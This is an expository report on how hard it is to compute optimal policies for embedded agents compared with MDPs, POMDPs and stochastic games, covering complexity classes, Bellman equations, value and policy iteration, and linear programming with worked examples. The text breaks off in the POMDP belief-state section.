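# How hard it is to compute optimal policies for embedded agents, compared with MDPs, POMDPs and stochastic games

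## What is an optimal policy, and what changes when the agent is part of its environment?

In a sequential decision problem, an agent acts repeatedly, and each action affects both its immediate reward and the situations it will face later. A policy specifies which action the agent takes, or the probability of each action, for everything it may have observed. An optimal policy achieves the highest possible expected total reward. Researchers in operations research, control engineering and artificial intelligence have studied how to compute optimal policies since the 1950s, and they know a good deal about how long the computation must take for the standard models.

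Standard models of sequential decision-making place the agent outside the environment it acts on. An embedded agent's sensors, actuators and decision procedure are parts of the environment, so other parts of the environment can read, copy, change or destroy it. A household robot that can lose a camera is embedded in this sense, and so is a program whose files other programs on the same computer can edit. This report compares the difficulty of finding an optimal policy for such agents with the difficulty in three older models: the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the agent sees the full state of the world; the partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which it receives only partial information about that state; and the stochastic game, in which several agents with their own rewards jointly influence how the state changes.

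### The Markov decision process

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, writes an MDP as a tuple (S, A, T, R, γ, b₀):

- S is a finite set of states, the situations the world can be in.
- A is a finite set of actions.
- T gives, for each state and action, the probability of each possible next state.
- R gives the reward for each step.
- γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and it sets how much less a later reward counts than an earlier one.
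- b₀ gives the probability of starting in each state.

"Markov" refers to T: the next state depends on the current state and action alone, and the earlier history adds nothing. A policy π for an MDP therefore needs only to map each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. Its value from a state s is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it collects,

V(π, s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ],

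where rₜ is the reward at step t when the agent starts in s and follows π. The horizon is the number of steps over which the sum runs. It may be finite, or infinite as in the formula, and with an infinite horizon the discount factor keeps the sum finite. Discounting is a modelling convenience with odd consequences at long range: far enough into the future, any catastrophe weighs less than a trivial pleasure today.

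Garrido-Merchán's smallest example is a corridor of three cells. At each step the agent tries to move left or right, succeeding with probability 0.8 and otherwise staying where it is. Entering the right-hand cell gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. There are no other rewards, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The optimal policy is to always try to move right. From the middle cell, the agent then gets the reward on its first step with probability 0.8 and stays in place with probability 0.2, so the cell's value v satisfies v = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × v, which gives v ≈ 0.976. The value of the left-hand cell under the same policy is about 0.857. A policy that chooses left or right with equal probability at every step has a value of only about 0.743 from the middle cell, if a wall stops the agent from leaving on the left.

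The optimal policy is easy to see in this corridor. In general, though, an MDP with n states and two actions has 2ⁿ deterministic policies, far too many to compare one by one when n is large. Solving an MDP efficiently therefore requires a method that avoids comparing them all. Such methods include dynamic programming and linear programming.

### What counts as tractable

Computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty by how the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the length of its description. They usually count a problem as tractable when some algorithm solves every instance in a number of steps polynomial in that length, such as n³ for a description of n symbols. Exponential growth is much faster. At n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is more than 10³⁰. To compare problems, they restate the search for a best policy as the yes-or-no question of whether some policy has a value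 of at least v.

The length of the description depends on how the problem is written down. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) distinguishes flat descriptions from compact ones. A flat description lists every state and gives, for each action, a table with one row and one column per state. A compact description treats a state as a set of answers to yes-or-no questions and gives short rules for how an action changes each answer. In the paper's sand castle example, the two questions are whether there is a moat and whether there is a castle. Digging produces a moat with probability 1/2. Building a castle succeeds with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there isn't, and a failed attempt may destroy the moat.

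Two yes-or-no questions give four states, so a table is manageable. Thirty questions give about a billion states, and the table for a single action has about 10¹⁸ entries, while the compact description is still thirty small decision trees per action. Liberatore (2004) points out that the size of a full listing is always exponential in the number of state variables.

How hard it is to compute an optimal policy depends on how the problem is described. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) shows that it takes polynomial time for an MDP written out as a table. For compact descriptions of fully observable problems, Littman and colleagues report that deciding whether a good enough plan exists is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* (Mundhenk, Goldsmith, Lusena and colleagues,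 2000) also concludes that no polynomial-time method can exist if the description is sufficiently succinct. An algorithm that needs a billion steps for a billion states is fast relative to the size of the table, but far too slow relative to the size of a thirty-rule description of the same states. Littman and colleagues also note that the only plans that work may be exponentially long, so even writing one down can be impractical.

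### The classes

Complexity classes group yes-or-no problems by the resources that answering them takes. These are the ones that matter for policies, each containing those above it:

- P contains the problems that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time.
- NP contains the problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.
- ∃ℝ, the existential theory of the reals, contains the problems that translate efficiently into the question whether some real numbers satisfy given polynomial equations and inequalities.
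- PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs.
- EXP contains the problems that an algorithm can answer in exponential time.
- NEXP contains the problems for which every "yes" has a proof, possibly exponentially long, that an algorithm can check in exponential time.

Undecidable problems are harder than all of these, because no algorithm can answer such a problem correctly on every input, even with unlimited time and memory.

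A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, meaning that instances of each can be efficiently translated into instances of the hard problem with the same answer. A hard problem that also belongs to the class is complete for it. If a problem is hard for EXP or NEXP, no polynomial-time algorithm solves it, because both classes provably contain problems outside P. Hardness for NP, ∃ℝ or PSPACE is weaker evidence, because nobody has proved that any of these classes differs from P, though almost everyone in the field expects that they all do.

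The existential theory of the reals is probably the least familiar entry, and it is relevant because a policy that randomises is a list of real numbers. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow, 2024) introduces it with the problem of placing guards in an art gallery so that they see every spot. This problem is not obviously in NP, because the guards may have to stand at points whose coordinates nobody can write as short fractions. The same difficulty arises with "some x satisfies x² = 2", and it can arise when the best probability for an action is irrational.

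∃ℝ contains NP because a logical formula becomes a set of equations if we replace each true-or-false variable with a number that must equal 1 or 0. John Canny proved in 1988 that PSPACE contains ∃ℝ. Where ∃ℝ lies between those two bounds is an open question. Schaefer and colleagues say that nobody can yet rule out that ∃ℝ equals NP, although most consider this unlikely, and *Some structural complexity results for ∃ℝ* (2025) still describes the question as wide open.

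Some problems always have a solution, so the task is to find one rather than to decide whether one exists. Computing an equilibrium of a game is the standard example. *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues, 2020) describes the class PPAD through a puzzle about arrows between 2ⁿ points. Each point has at most one arrow coming in and at most one going out, and a given starting point has an arrow out and none in. The task is to find another point where a path begins or ends. Such a point must exist because the path from the starting point has to stop somewhere. But the only description of the arrows is a small circuit that computes each point's neighbours, and the path may be exponentially long. PPAD contains the search problems that reduce to this puzzle, including the computation of Nash equilibria, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone.

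CLS, for "continuous local search", is a smaller class. Its typical problem is to find a point where gradient descent stops. Gradient descent repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that most reduces some quantity, and in a bounded region it must eventually reach a point where such steps no longer help. Fearnley and colleagues proved that CLS is exactly the overlap of PPAD with PLS, the class of problems that step-by-step improvement solves, and that the gradient descent problem is just as hard when the region is a square. Gradient descent can stop at a point that is not even the best in its neighbourhood, and finding the best point overall is harder.

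Problems in PPAD and CLS are probably hard, but they cannot be NP-hard unless NP equals co-NP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. A solution to a PPAD or CLS problem always exists and is easy to check, so if the problem were NP-hard, its solutions would be short proofs of "no" for every problem in NP, which few theorists believe is possible.

### The agent inside

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to explain what changes when an agent is part of its environment. Alexei plays a video game, which he can treat as a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't part of the game. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to improve. She has no fixed input and output channels, she is smaller than her world, she can reason about and modify herself, and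 she is made of the same kind of parts as everything else. The paper calls agents like Alexei "dualistic" and observes that the best existing theories of rational agency are mostly about them.

An MDP is one of those theories, because T and R depend on the state and action but not on the policy π. The agent influences the world only through its actions. Nothing that happens in the world can change the policy, the policy chooses each action exactly once, and the world responds to an action in the same way whichever policy chose it. The world also doesn't change while the agent works out what to do.

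Miles (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes with Embedded Agents*, a master's thesis at the University of Kentucky, makes a longer list. Reinforcement learning, the study of algorithms that find policies mostly by trial and error, is in his view "fully applicable" only under seven conditions:

1. Nothing can destroy the agent.
2. Nothing can modify, add or remove its actuators.
3. Nothing can modify, add or remove its sensors.
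4. Other agents can neither observe nor change its learning algorithm and parameters.
5. It has enough parameters to model the environment extensively.
6. The environment delivers a well-specified reward directly to it, through a channel that is invisible and that nothing can corrupt.
7. No single action permanently forfeits more than a small amount of utility.

Miles uses "fully applicable" to mean that simulations will be accurate and proofs about the algorithms will hold. He argues that the conditions fail in areas where people most want to use these methods, such as robotics, where learning by trial and error could break the robot.

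A problem can fail one of the seven and still be an MDP, at least for a planner who already knows T and R. A deadly trap is a state that the agent never leaves and that gives no reward. It defeats a learner who can discover it only by falling in, but an optimal policy avoids it. Damage to the agent can also be included in the state. Miles describes how a POMDP can represent an agent picking up a camera by moving the process to another layer of states, where everything works as before except that the observations are richer. He finds this "ontologically problematic", since the agent has moved to an entirely different set of states although nothing about its actions has changed. For computing policies, the number of states is a more serious problem. It grows in proportion to the number of conditions the agent might be in, and an agent with a single kilobyte of alterable memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible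 conditions. A table that large cannot be written out, so the MDP must be described compactly, and the worse of the two complexity results for MDPs applies.

The MDP model also fails, in a different way, when another party inspects the agent's policy and acts on what it finds. Two policies that take the same action in the same state can then lead to different results, which the transition function T cannot express because it depends only on the state and the action. Adding the policy to the state doesn't fix this, because the state would then already determine what the agent will do, leaving no action to choose.

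Demski and Garrabrant put this difficulty at the centre of their account. Ordinary optimisation needs a function from actions to outcomes, but Emmy has only a world in which she takes one action. Their example is an agent that can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about the money. It knows its own source code and decides by searching for proofs of what each action would yield. Suppose it finds a proof that taking the $5 yields $5 and taking the $10 yields $0. It then takes the $5, which makes the claim about the $10 true, because in logic a conditional with a false "if" part is always true. This reasoning is circular, but the proof exists by Löb's theorem, which says that a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can prove the statement itself. With enough search, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

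Searching for proofs in a different order can avoid this problem in such a simple world, as Demski and Garrabrant note, but they add that misleading proofs can also be short. An agent that reasons with probabilities faces a similar problem. If it is certain that it will not take the $10, it cannot compute its expected reward given that it does, because the calculation divides by zero.

Even if the value of an untaken action is undefined, an optimal policy can be defined by having a designer outside the world compare policies. The designer considers each program that the agent might run, works out what would follow from installing it, and picks the best. The chosen policy is ex ante optimal, meaning that it is the best of all policies as judged before the problem begins. *Embedded World-Models*, an essay by Demski and Garrabrant in the same Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) series,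 attributes an approach of this kind to Laurent Orseau and objects that embedded agents cannot step outside the universe to think about how to think. The objection is fair if one wants a theory of how Emmy should reason, but it has less force against the question of how hard her optimal policy is to compute, which the designer's standpoint makes precise enough to study.

Unlike the designer, however, Emmy uses time and resources to compute. MIRI's essay points out that an agent inside its environment cannot hold an exact model of that environment, because the model would have to include the agent, and a complete self-model would be as big as the agent. The world also changes while she deliberates. Miles relaxes the assumption of unlimited computation least. The closest item on his list is the requirement for enough parameters to model the environment, and in his formal model, the Markov decision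 process with embedded agents (MDPEA), a common clock still advances only after every agent has chosen. He leaves limits on his agents' computing resources to future work.

He leaves optimal policies aside as well. His thesis presents a learning algorithm for one narrow task, deciding whether to accept a modification to oneself, but he says that finding optimal policies for MDPEAs in general is "of course out of scope". A footnote explains that MDPEAs are more general than MDPs, POMDPs or stochastic games, and that researchers have already spent years and written hundreds of papers on each of those.

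This argument for difficulty relies on a reduction but doesn't give the translation. If every instance of the three older models can be efficiently translated into an MDPEA, the embedded problem is at least as hard as the hardest of them. Miles is more cautious elsewhere in the thesis, where he says that not all extensions of the MDP are exact instances of his model, although it can emulate their essential dynamics. The number of papers is also a poor measure of difficulty. Computing an optimal policy for an MDP in table form takes polynomial time, while Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that hiding the state makes the problem PSPACE-complete. "At least as hard as an MDP" and "at least as hard as a POMDP" are therefore very different claims, and neither establishes how much harder the problem becomes when the environment can read, copy or rewrite the agent.

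## Why can Markov decision processes be solved efficiently, and when does that stop?

An MDP has exponentially many policies, but an algorithm can find the best one while examining very few of the others. This is possible because, after its first step, the agent faces the same problem from a different state. Richard Bellman expressed this as an equation in the 1950s, and the standard algorithms for MDPs all solve that equation in different ways.

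In a small example, a machine is either working or broken. The owner of a working machine can run it, for a reward of 10 and a probability of 0.2 that it breaks, or maintain it, for a reward of 6 and no risk of breaking. A broken machine can only be repaired, which earns no reward, and it works again at the next step. The discount factor is 0.9. The owner wants to know whether the extra immediate reward of 4 from running the machine is worth the occasional step lost to repair.

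### The Bellman equation

Let R(s, a) be the expected reward for taking action a in state s, and T(s, a, s′) the probability that s′ comes next. Separating the first step of a policy's value from the rest gives

V(π, s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ T(s, π(s), s′) V(π, s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. For a given policy, this is a system of n linear equations in n unknowns, which ordinary elimination solves in about n³ operations. If the owner always maintains the machine, the value v of the working state satisfies v = 6 + 0.9v, so v = 60. The broken state is worth 0.9 × 60 = 54.

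Now let V*(s) be the highest value that any policy achieves from s, including policies that remember the past or randomise. Suppose the agent takes action a in s and arrives in s′. Nothing it does from there can earn more than V*(s′), and it can earn that much by behaving as if it had just started in s′. Starting with a and then acting as well as possible is therefore worth R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V*(s′), and the best first action is the one that makes this largest:

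V*(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V*(s′) ].

This is the Bellman optimality equation. A policy that takes a maximising action in every state is optimal from every starting state, so the agent needs neither memory nor randomness.

The derivation assumes that once the agent is in s′, what happens next does not depend on the earlier history. This is the Markov property. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999) point out in *Decision-Theoretic Planning* that it is a property of the model, not of the system the model describes. If the next state depends on the last k states, the model can be made Markov by having each state record the last k, but the new model has more states. The derivation also assumes that the agent observes s′, because the best way to continue may differ from state to state. If the state is hidden, the agent has to plan over its beliefs about the state instead.

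Rewards also have to add up and be discounted by the same factor γ at every step, so that the problem remaining after each step is the original one multiplied by γ. Littman (1996), in *Algorithms for Sequential Decision Making*, interprets 1 − γ as the probability that rewards stop after any given step. The expected number of steps remaining is then 1/(1 − γ) however long the agent has been running, so the agent has no reason to change its policy over time. With a fixed deadline, the best action can depend on how many steps are left.

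Finally, T and R must not depend on the policy. In the argument, we choose the action in s while treating V*(s′) as fixed, which is invalid if the environment's behaviour in s′ depends on what the policy would do in s.

### Value iteration

The maximum makes the Bellman equation non-linear, so elimination no longer solves it. Value iteration starts with a guess, usually V₀ = 0 in every state, and repeatedly puts the current values into the right-hand side to get new ones:

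Vₜ₊₁(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) Vₜ(s′) ].

If the values start at zero, Vₜ(s) is the most the agent could earn from s in t steps. For the machine, the values of the working and broken states are 10 and 0 after one iteration, 17.2 and 9 after two, and 24.0 and 15.5 after three. They approach 84.7 and 76.3.

The values converge because the update is a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the distance between any two sets of values to at most γ times what it was. If two sets of values differ by at most d in any state, then for each action the update averages both over the same next states with the same probabilities, so the averages also differ by at most d. Discounting lowers this bound to γd, and adding the same reward to both leaves it unchanged. The update then takes the largest result over all actions, and if two lists of numbers differ by at most γd entry by entry, so do their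 largest entries.

The update leaves V* unchanged, because V* satisfies the Bellman equation. So the distance from Vₜ to V* is at most γᵗ times the initial distance. The same argument shows that the equation has only one solution, since the update would have to bring two different solutions closer together while leaving both unchanged. For the machine, the initial error is 84.7, so 43 iterations are enough to bring every value within 1 of V*, and 86 are enough to bring it within 0.01.

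In practice the initial error is unknown, but the size of the last change can be used instead. If no value moved by more than ε in the last iteration, later iterations can move it by at most γε + γ²ε + … = γε/(1 − γ) in total. The same bound applies to the difference between the computed values and the true values of the policy that takes the maximising actions of that last iteration. That policy's value is therefore within 2γε/(1 − γ) of optimal in every state, or 18ε when γ is 0.9.

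The right policy for the machine appears in the first iteration, long before the values settle. In other problems it can appear late. In an example of Littman's, one action costs nothing now and 1 at every later step, while the other costs γ²/(1 − γ) now and nothing afterwards. With γ = 0.9 the totals are 9 and 8.1, so the second action is better. But value iteration counts only as many future costs as it has had iterations, so the first action's computed total stays lower for more than 20 iterations. With γ = 0.99 it stays lower for more than 450.

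This dependence on the discount factor is value iteration's weakness. Littman bounds the number of iterations needed for an exactly optimal policy by a polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, the number of digits in the problem's data and 1/(1 − γ). The term 1/(1 − γ) can be exponential in the length of the input. For example, a discount factor of 0.999999 has only six decimal digits but makes 1/(1 − γ) equal to a million. Value iteration takes polynomial time if the discount factor is fixed in advance, but not in general.

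### Policy iteration

Ronald Howard's policy iteration algorithm, from 1960, works with policies directly. It computes the current policy's value by solving linear equations, then switches each state to the action that looks best given those values. It repeats these steps until no switch improves the policy.

Start with the policy that always maintains the machine, worth 60 from the working state and 54 from the broken one. Running the machine once and maintaining it ever after is worth

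10 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 54) = 62.92.

This is more than 60, so the improvement step switches to "run". The value v of always running the machine satisfies v = 10 + 0.9 × (0.8v + 0.2 × 0.9v), which gives v = 10/0.118, or about 84.7. Maintaining it once and then running it is worth 82.3, so the algorithm stops. Deviating once from the old policy would have gained 2.92, but the new policy gains almost 25 because the owner now runs the machine at every opportunity.

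A switch never makes a policy worse. If taking the new actions for one step and then returning to the old policy loses nothing from any state, then taking them for two steps loses nothing either, and the same holds for any number of steps. Every iteration before the last strictly improves the value of some state, so no policy repeats and the algorithm must finish. But this argument alone doesn't show that it finishes quickly. With k actions in each of n states, *Improved bound on the worst case complexity of Policy Iteration* (2014) gives an upper bound of roughly k/(k − 1) · kⁿ/n iterations, which is not much better than trying all kⁿ policies.

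### Linear programming

A better guarantee comes from rewriting the Bellman equation as a linear program, a problem of minimising or maximising a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities. Choose a number v(s) for each state so as to

minimise Σ v(s), subject to v(s) ≥ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) v(s′) for every s and a.

V* satisfies all of these inequalities. Any other v that satisfies them is at least as large as V* in every state, because value iteration started from v never raises any state's value and converges to V*. The minimum is therefore V*. For the machine, the constraints are w ≥ 10 + 0.72w + 0.18b, w ≥ 6 + 0.9w and b ≥ 0.9w, where w and b are the values of the working and broken states. The smallest numbers that satisfy them are again 84.7 and 76.3.

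Every linear program has a dual, in which variables and constraints swap roles. Littman explains that in the dual of this one, each variable measures how much "flow" leaves a state through a given action, with one unit starting in each state and a fraction 1 − γ of the flow disappearing at every step. In the best flow for the machine, 16.1 units go through "run" and 3.9 through "repair". Running the machine earns 10 per unit, or 161 in total, which is the sum of the two optimal values. The dual is also convenient for adding conditions, such as a limit on how often the machine may break.

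Linear programs can be solved in time polynomial in the number of variables, constraints and digits in the data. An MDP given as a table can be written as a linear program of polynomial size, so it can be solved in polynomial time, even if the discount factor is part of the input. The optimal values are fractions of polynomial length, and some optimal policy doesn't randomise, so the irrational probabilities associated with the class ∃ℝ aren't needed.

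Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that the problem is also P-complete, whether the agent maximises discounted reward, average reward or total reward over a horizon of at most polynomial length. (Completeness for P uses a more restrictive kind of translation than the other classes do, because a polynomial-time translation could solve the problem outright.) Using many processors at once therefore probably cannot speed up solving an MDP very much, because if it could, it could do the same for every problem in P. They also found that MDPs with deterministic transitions do have fast parallel algorithms, so chance makes the problem harder in at least this respect.

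### How many iterations does policy iteration need?

The linear-programming bound grows with the number of digits in the rewards and probabilities. An algorithm is strongly polynomial if its number of arithmetic operations depends only on the number of states and actions. Yinyu Ye proved in 2011 that policy iteration has this property when the discount factor is fixed. Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick (2010), in *Strategy iteration is strongly polynomial for 2-player turn-based stochastic games*, whose preprint appeared before the journal version of Ye's paper, improved his bound to the order of

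m/(1 − γ) × log( n/(1 − γ) )

iterations, where n is the number of states and m the number of actions summed over all states.

Bruno Scherrer later gave a short version of the argument. Suppose the current policy is not optimal. Each action it uses has a shortfall, the amount lost by taking that action once and acting optimally afterwards. Let the largest shortfall be Δ, for action a in state s. The policy loses at most Δ at every step, so its value is within Δ/(1 − γ) of optimal. Any policy that takes a in s is at least Δ below optimal there. Policy iteration is never slower than value iteration, so each round multiplies the worst error, the largest gap from the optimal value in any state, by γ or less. After k rounds, where γᵏ is less than 1 − γ, the worst error is below Δ, and no later policy can take a in s. With γ = 0.9, 22 rounds are enough to eliminate an action. For a thousand states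 with two actions each, this limits policy iteration to about 44,000 rounds, even though there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ policies.

Value iteration is not strongly polynomial for discounted MDPs. Feinberg and Huang (2013), in *The Value Iteration Algorithm is Not Strongly Polynomial for Discounted Dynamic Programming*, showed that even for a fixed discount factor, the number of iterations can depend on the data as well as on the number of states and actions. The difficulty comes from requiring an exactly optimal policy. Value iteration is strongly polynomial for computing nearly optimal policies, according to *Strong Polynomiality of the Value Iteration Algorithm for Computing Nearly Optimal Policies* (2020).

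The guarantee for policy iteration requires a fixed discount factor. *Exponential Lower Bounds For Policy Iteration* (Fearnley, 2010) adapts Oliver Friedmann's two-player game example to construct MDPs on which policy iteration takes exponentially many iterations under total or average reward. The best previous lower bound was n + 6 iterations. In 2012, Hollanders and colleagues extended the result to discounted MDPs in which the discount factor may approach 1 as the problem grows. However, *Policy iteration for perfect information stochastic mean payoff games* (2013) gives a strongly polynomial bound for average-reward games, and hence for MDPs, in which play returns to a particular state within a bounded expected time.

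All these exponential examples use random transitions. For deterministic MDPs, Thomas Dueholm Hansen conjectured that policy iteration never needs more iterations than there are state–action pairs. *Lower Bound on Howard Policy Iteration for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2025) constructs problems with 2n states and about 1.5n² state–action pairs where policy iteration needs about n²/2 iterations, which is consistent with the conjecture.

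Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, refuted it. In their examples, the successive policies encode a binary counter. The actions chosen in one group of states encode a number, auxiliary states detect which digits have to flip, and in the discounted version every fifth policy encodes the next number. A counter with d digits takes 118d + 9 states, so 2,369 states (20 digits) are enough to force more than five million iterations.

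Dantzig's rule, by contrast, makes only the single most profitable switch in the whole MDP and then recomputes all the values. It is strongly polynomial on deterministic MDPs, even though making one switch at a time sounds slower. Zhong and Ye attribute the difference to "algorithmic anarchy", because Howard's method makes the best switch in every state simultaneously, using values that the other switches are about to make obsolete.

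The discounted examples need a discount factor unrealistically close to 1. With 2,369 states, 1 − γ is less than 10⁻¹⁴⁰⁰, so the expected horizon is longer than 10¹⁴⁰⁰ steps. The average-reward examples don't rely on a discount factor. With 880 states and at most four actions in each, policy iteration spends more than six million iterations on policies that earn less than half the optimal average reward. These results apply only to policy iteration, and linear programming solves the same problems in polynomial time. According to *An Analysis of Primal-Dual Algorithms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2016), it was an open question whether any algorithm is strongly polynomial for all discounted MDPs. When the discount factor is part of the input, the strongly polynomial bounds that Zhong and Ye review cover only MDPs with deterministic transitions.

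### Succinct MDPs and the curse of dimensionality

All the bounds so far are polynomial in the number of states, but realistic problems have very many states. Boutilier and colleagues use the example of an office robot that fetches coffee, delivers mail and tidies a laboratory. Its world has six features: the robot's location (five possibilities), the laboratory's tidiness (five levels), and four yes-or-no facts, such as whether the robot is holding coffee. That makes 400 states, and every further yes-or-no fact doubles the number. Bellman called this exponential growth the curse of dimensionality.

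For succinct MDPs, which have a compact description instead of a table, deciding whether a good enough policy exists is EXP-complete, as Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk report. The problem is in EXP because one can write out the exponentially large table and solve the linear program. The hardness proof uses two-player board games whose positions take n bits to describe and which can last for exponentially many moves. Deciding which player can force a win in such games is EXP-hard in general. A game of this kind becomes a succinct MDP if the agent plays one side, coin flips choose the other side's moves, and a counter in the state ends the game after a set number of moves. Every line of play has some chance of occurring, so the agent wins with probability 1 only if its policy beats every possible reply. A polynomial-time algorithm for succinct MDPs would therefore solve these games in polynomial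 time, which is impossible.

Hardness in the worst case doesn't rule out good methods for problems with helpful structure. Factored models record, for each feature, the few other features that influence its next value. Delivering coffee, for example, changes whether the robot is holding coffee and whether a request is outstanding, but neither affects nor depends on the mail. Boutilier and colleagues survey algorithms that use such independence to treat many states as one. If tidiness affected neither the reward nor any other feature, a planner could merge its five levels and reduce 400 states to 80. The savings depend on the optimal values being as simple as the rules, but simple rules can produce very complicated values, as in chess.

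### Sampling and Q-learning

A planner can also avoid the table by simulating. From the current state it samples a few outcomes of each action, then a few outcomes of each action from each of those, and so on to some depth, and works backwards with the Bellman equation. The amount of computation depends on the depth, not on the number of states. With seven actions and ten samples of each, every extra step multiplies the work by 70. When γ is 0.9, a tenth of the total weight of future rewards lies beyond step 22, and a full tree of that depth takes more than 10⁴⁰ simulated steps. Plain sampling therefore avoids computation exponential in the number of features but requires computation exponential in the horizon, so practical programs have to search only the promising parts of the tree.

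Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced, needs neither T nor R. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Whenever it takes a in s, receives reward r and arrives in s′, it updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) ].

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much each new experience changes an estimate. Suppose all estimates for the machine start at 0 and α is 0.5. The owner runs the machine and it keeps working, so the estimate for "run" becomes 5. The owner runs it again and it breaks, and the estimate becomes 7.5. The repair then gets an estimate of 0.5 × 0.9 × 7.5, or about 3.4. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state and α decreases at a suitable rate, the estimates converge to the true values, here 84.7 for "run" and 82.3 for "maintain".

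Each Q-learning update does, on average, what one step of value iteration would do, so Q-learning relies on the same contraction and the same assumptions about the environment. Littman notes that it uses experience very inefficiently, and that when experience is hard to get, an agent would do better to estimate the transition function T and reward function R and plan with them. Q-learning also needs a table entry for every state and action, so it still suffers from the curse of dimensionality.

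### Function approximation

The usual response is to replace the table with a formula that has far fewer parameters than there are states. In the linear case, each state–action pair has d features, φ(s, a), and the estimated value is a weighted sum of them, so the learner has to find only d weights for each step of the horizon. AlphaGo and its successors used neural networks instead, which worked very well but had little theory behind them.

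Whether the weights can be found efficiently depends on which policies have values that are linear in the features. According to *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability* (Karimi and Tan, 2025), efficient algorithms exist if every policy's value is linear and the learner can query a simulator at any state and action. If only the optimal values are linear, work from 2022 and 2023 gives quasi-polynomial and then exponential lower bounds.

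Karimi and Tan studied the case in between, where the values are linear for a particular set of policies and the learner has to do nearly as well as the best policy in that set. In their first set, each policy takes the action with the highest score under some weighting of a second list of features. Coming within 0.05 of the best of these policies is NP-hard, even with two actions and access to the simulator. The proof translates a version of the satisfiability problem, in which the aim is to satisfy as many clauses of a logical formula as possible, into this learning problem. Their second set contains softmax policies, which choose actions at random with higher probability for higher scores. For these, they show that the running time must be nearly exponential in the cube root of d, assuming that satisfiability takes exponential time even for randomised algorithms. A good policy can therefore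 be hard to find even when there is an accurate formula for the values of good policies.

Rohatgi and Foster (2025), in *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles*, ask instead whether reinforcement learning would be easy if ordinary prediction problems were. They mostly consider block MDPs, in which a small number of underlying states generate the agent's rich observations, such as camera images. Each image comes from only one state, so the image identifies the state in principle, but the agent has to learn which images come from the same state. The amount of experience required doesn't grow with the number of possible images, so the remaining obstacle is computation.

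The simplest prediction task is to estimate a quantity, such as a value, that depends on the state behind one image. Earlier work showed that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, an efficient method for this task is not always enough to explore a block MDP efficiently. Rohatgi and Foster proved that, under a mild condition, an efficient method for estimating quantities that depend on a pair of images is both sufficient and necessary.

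If the agent can return to any situation it has already seen, though, the single-image task is enough. This is possible in a simulator, but a robot that has just broken its own arm can't go back to before the break, so an embedded agent will often face the harder case. For low-rank MDPs, a broader class that includes block MDPs, Rohatgi and Foster give cryptographic evidence that the counterpart of the single-image task is insufficient even when the agent can return at will.

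## How much harder is planning when the state is hidden?

In a POMDP, the agent sees only observations that depend on the state. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2012), a survey chapter, lists robot navigation, medical treatment, spoken dialogue systems and the management of invasive species among the applications. Embedded agents nearly always face hidden state too, because they are smaller than their world and can't observe all of it at once.

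Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define a POMDP by adding two things to the states, actions, transitions and rewards of an MDP:

- Ω is a finite set of observations.
- O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′.

An agent that can't see the state can't use a policy that maps states to actions. It could choose each action from its latest observation alone, but then it would do the same thing in every corridor that looks the same. To act as well as possible, it has to take into account its whole history of actions and observations, which gets longer at every step.

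### Belief states

The agent can compress this history without losing anything useful. Its belief state b gives the probability b(s) of being in each state s, given everything it has done and observed. Suppose it now takes action a and observes o. Before the observation, the probability of having arrived in s′ is Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s), summed over the states s it might have come from. Bayes' rule multiplies this by the probability of seeing o in s′, and then divides by the total so that the new probabilities add up to 1:

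b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | b, a).

The denominator Pr(o | b, a) is the numerator summed over all s′, which is the probability of observing o at all.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with four squares in a row. The third is a goal that the agent recognises when it gets there, and the other three look alike. The agent is equally likely to start on any of those three. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes west, and a blocked move leaves the agent where it is. If the agent moves east and doesn't see the goal, its probabilities for squares one, two and four become 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. If it moves east again and still doesn't see the goal, they become 0.1, 0.164 and 0.736.

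Two histories that lead to the same belief also give the same probabilities for everything that can happen next. Beliefs therefore have the Markov property, and the POMDP becomes an MDP whose states are beliefs. Taking a in b earns Σ b(s) R(s, a) on average and leads to the updated belief b′ with probability Pr(o | b, a), so the Bellman equation is

V*(b) = maxₐ [ Σ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σ Pr(o | b, a) V*(b′) ],

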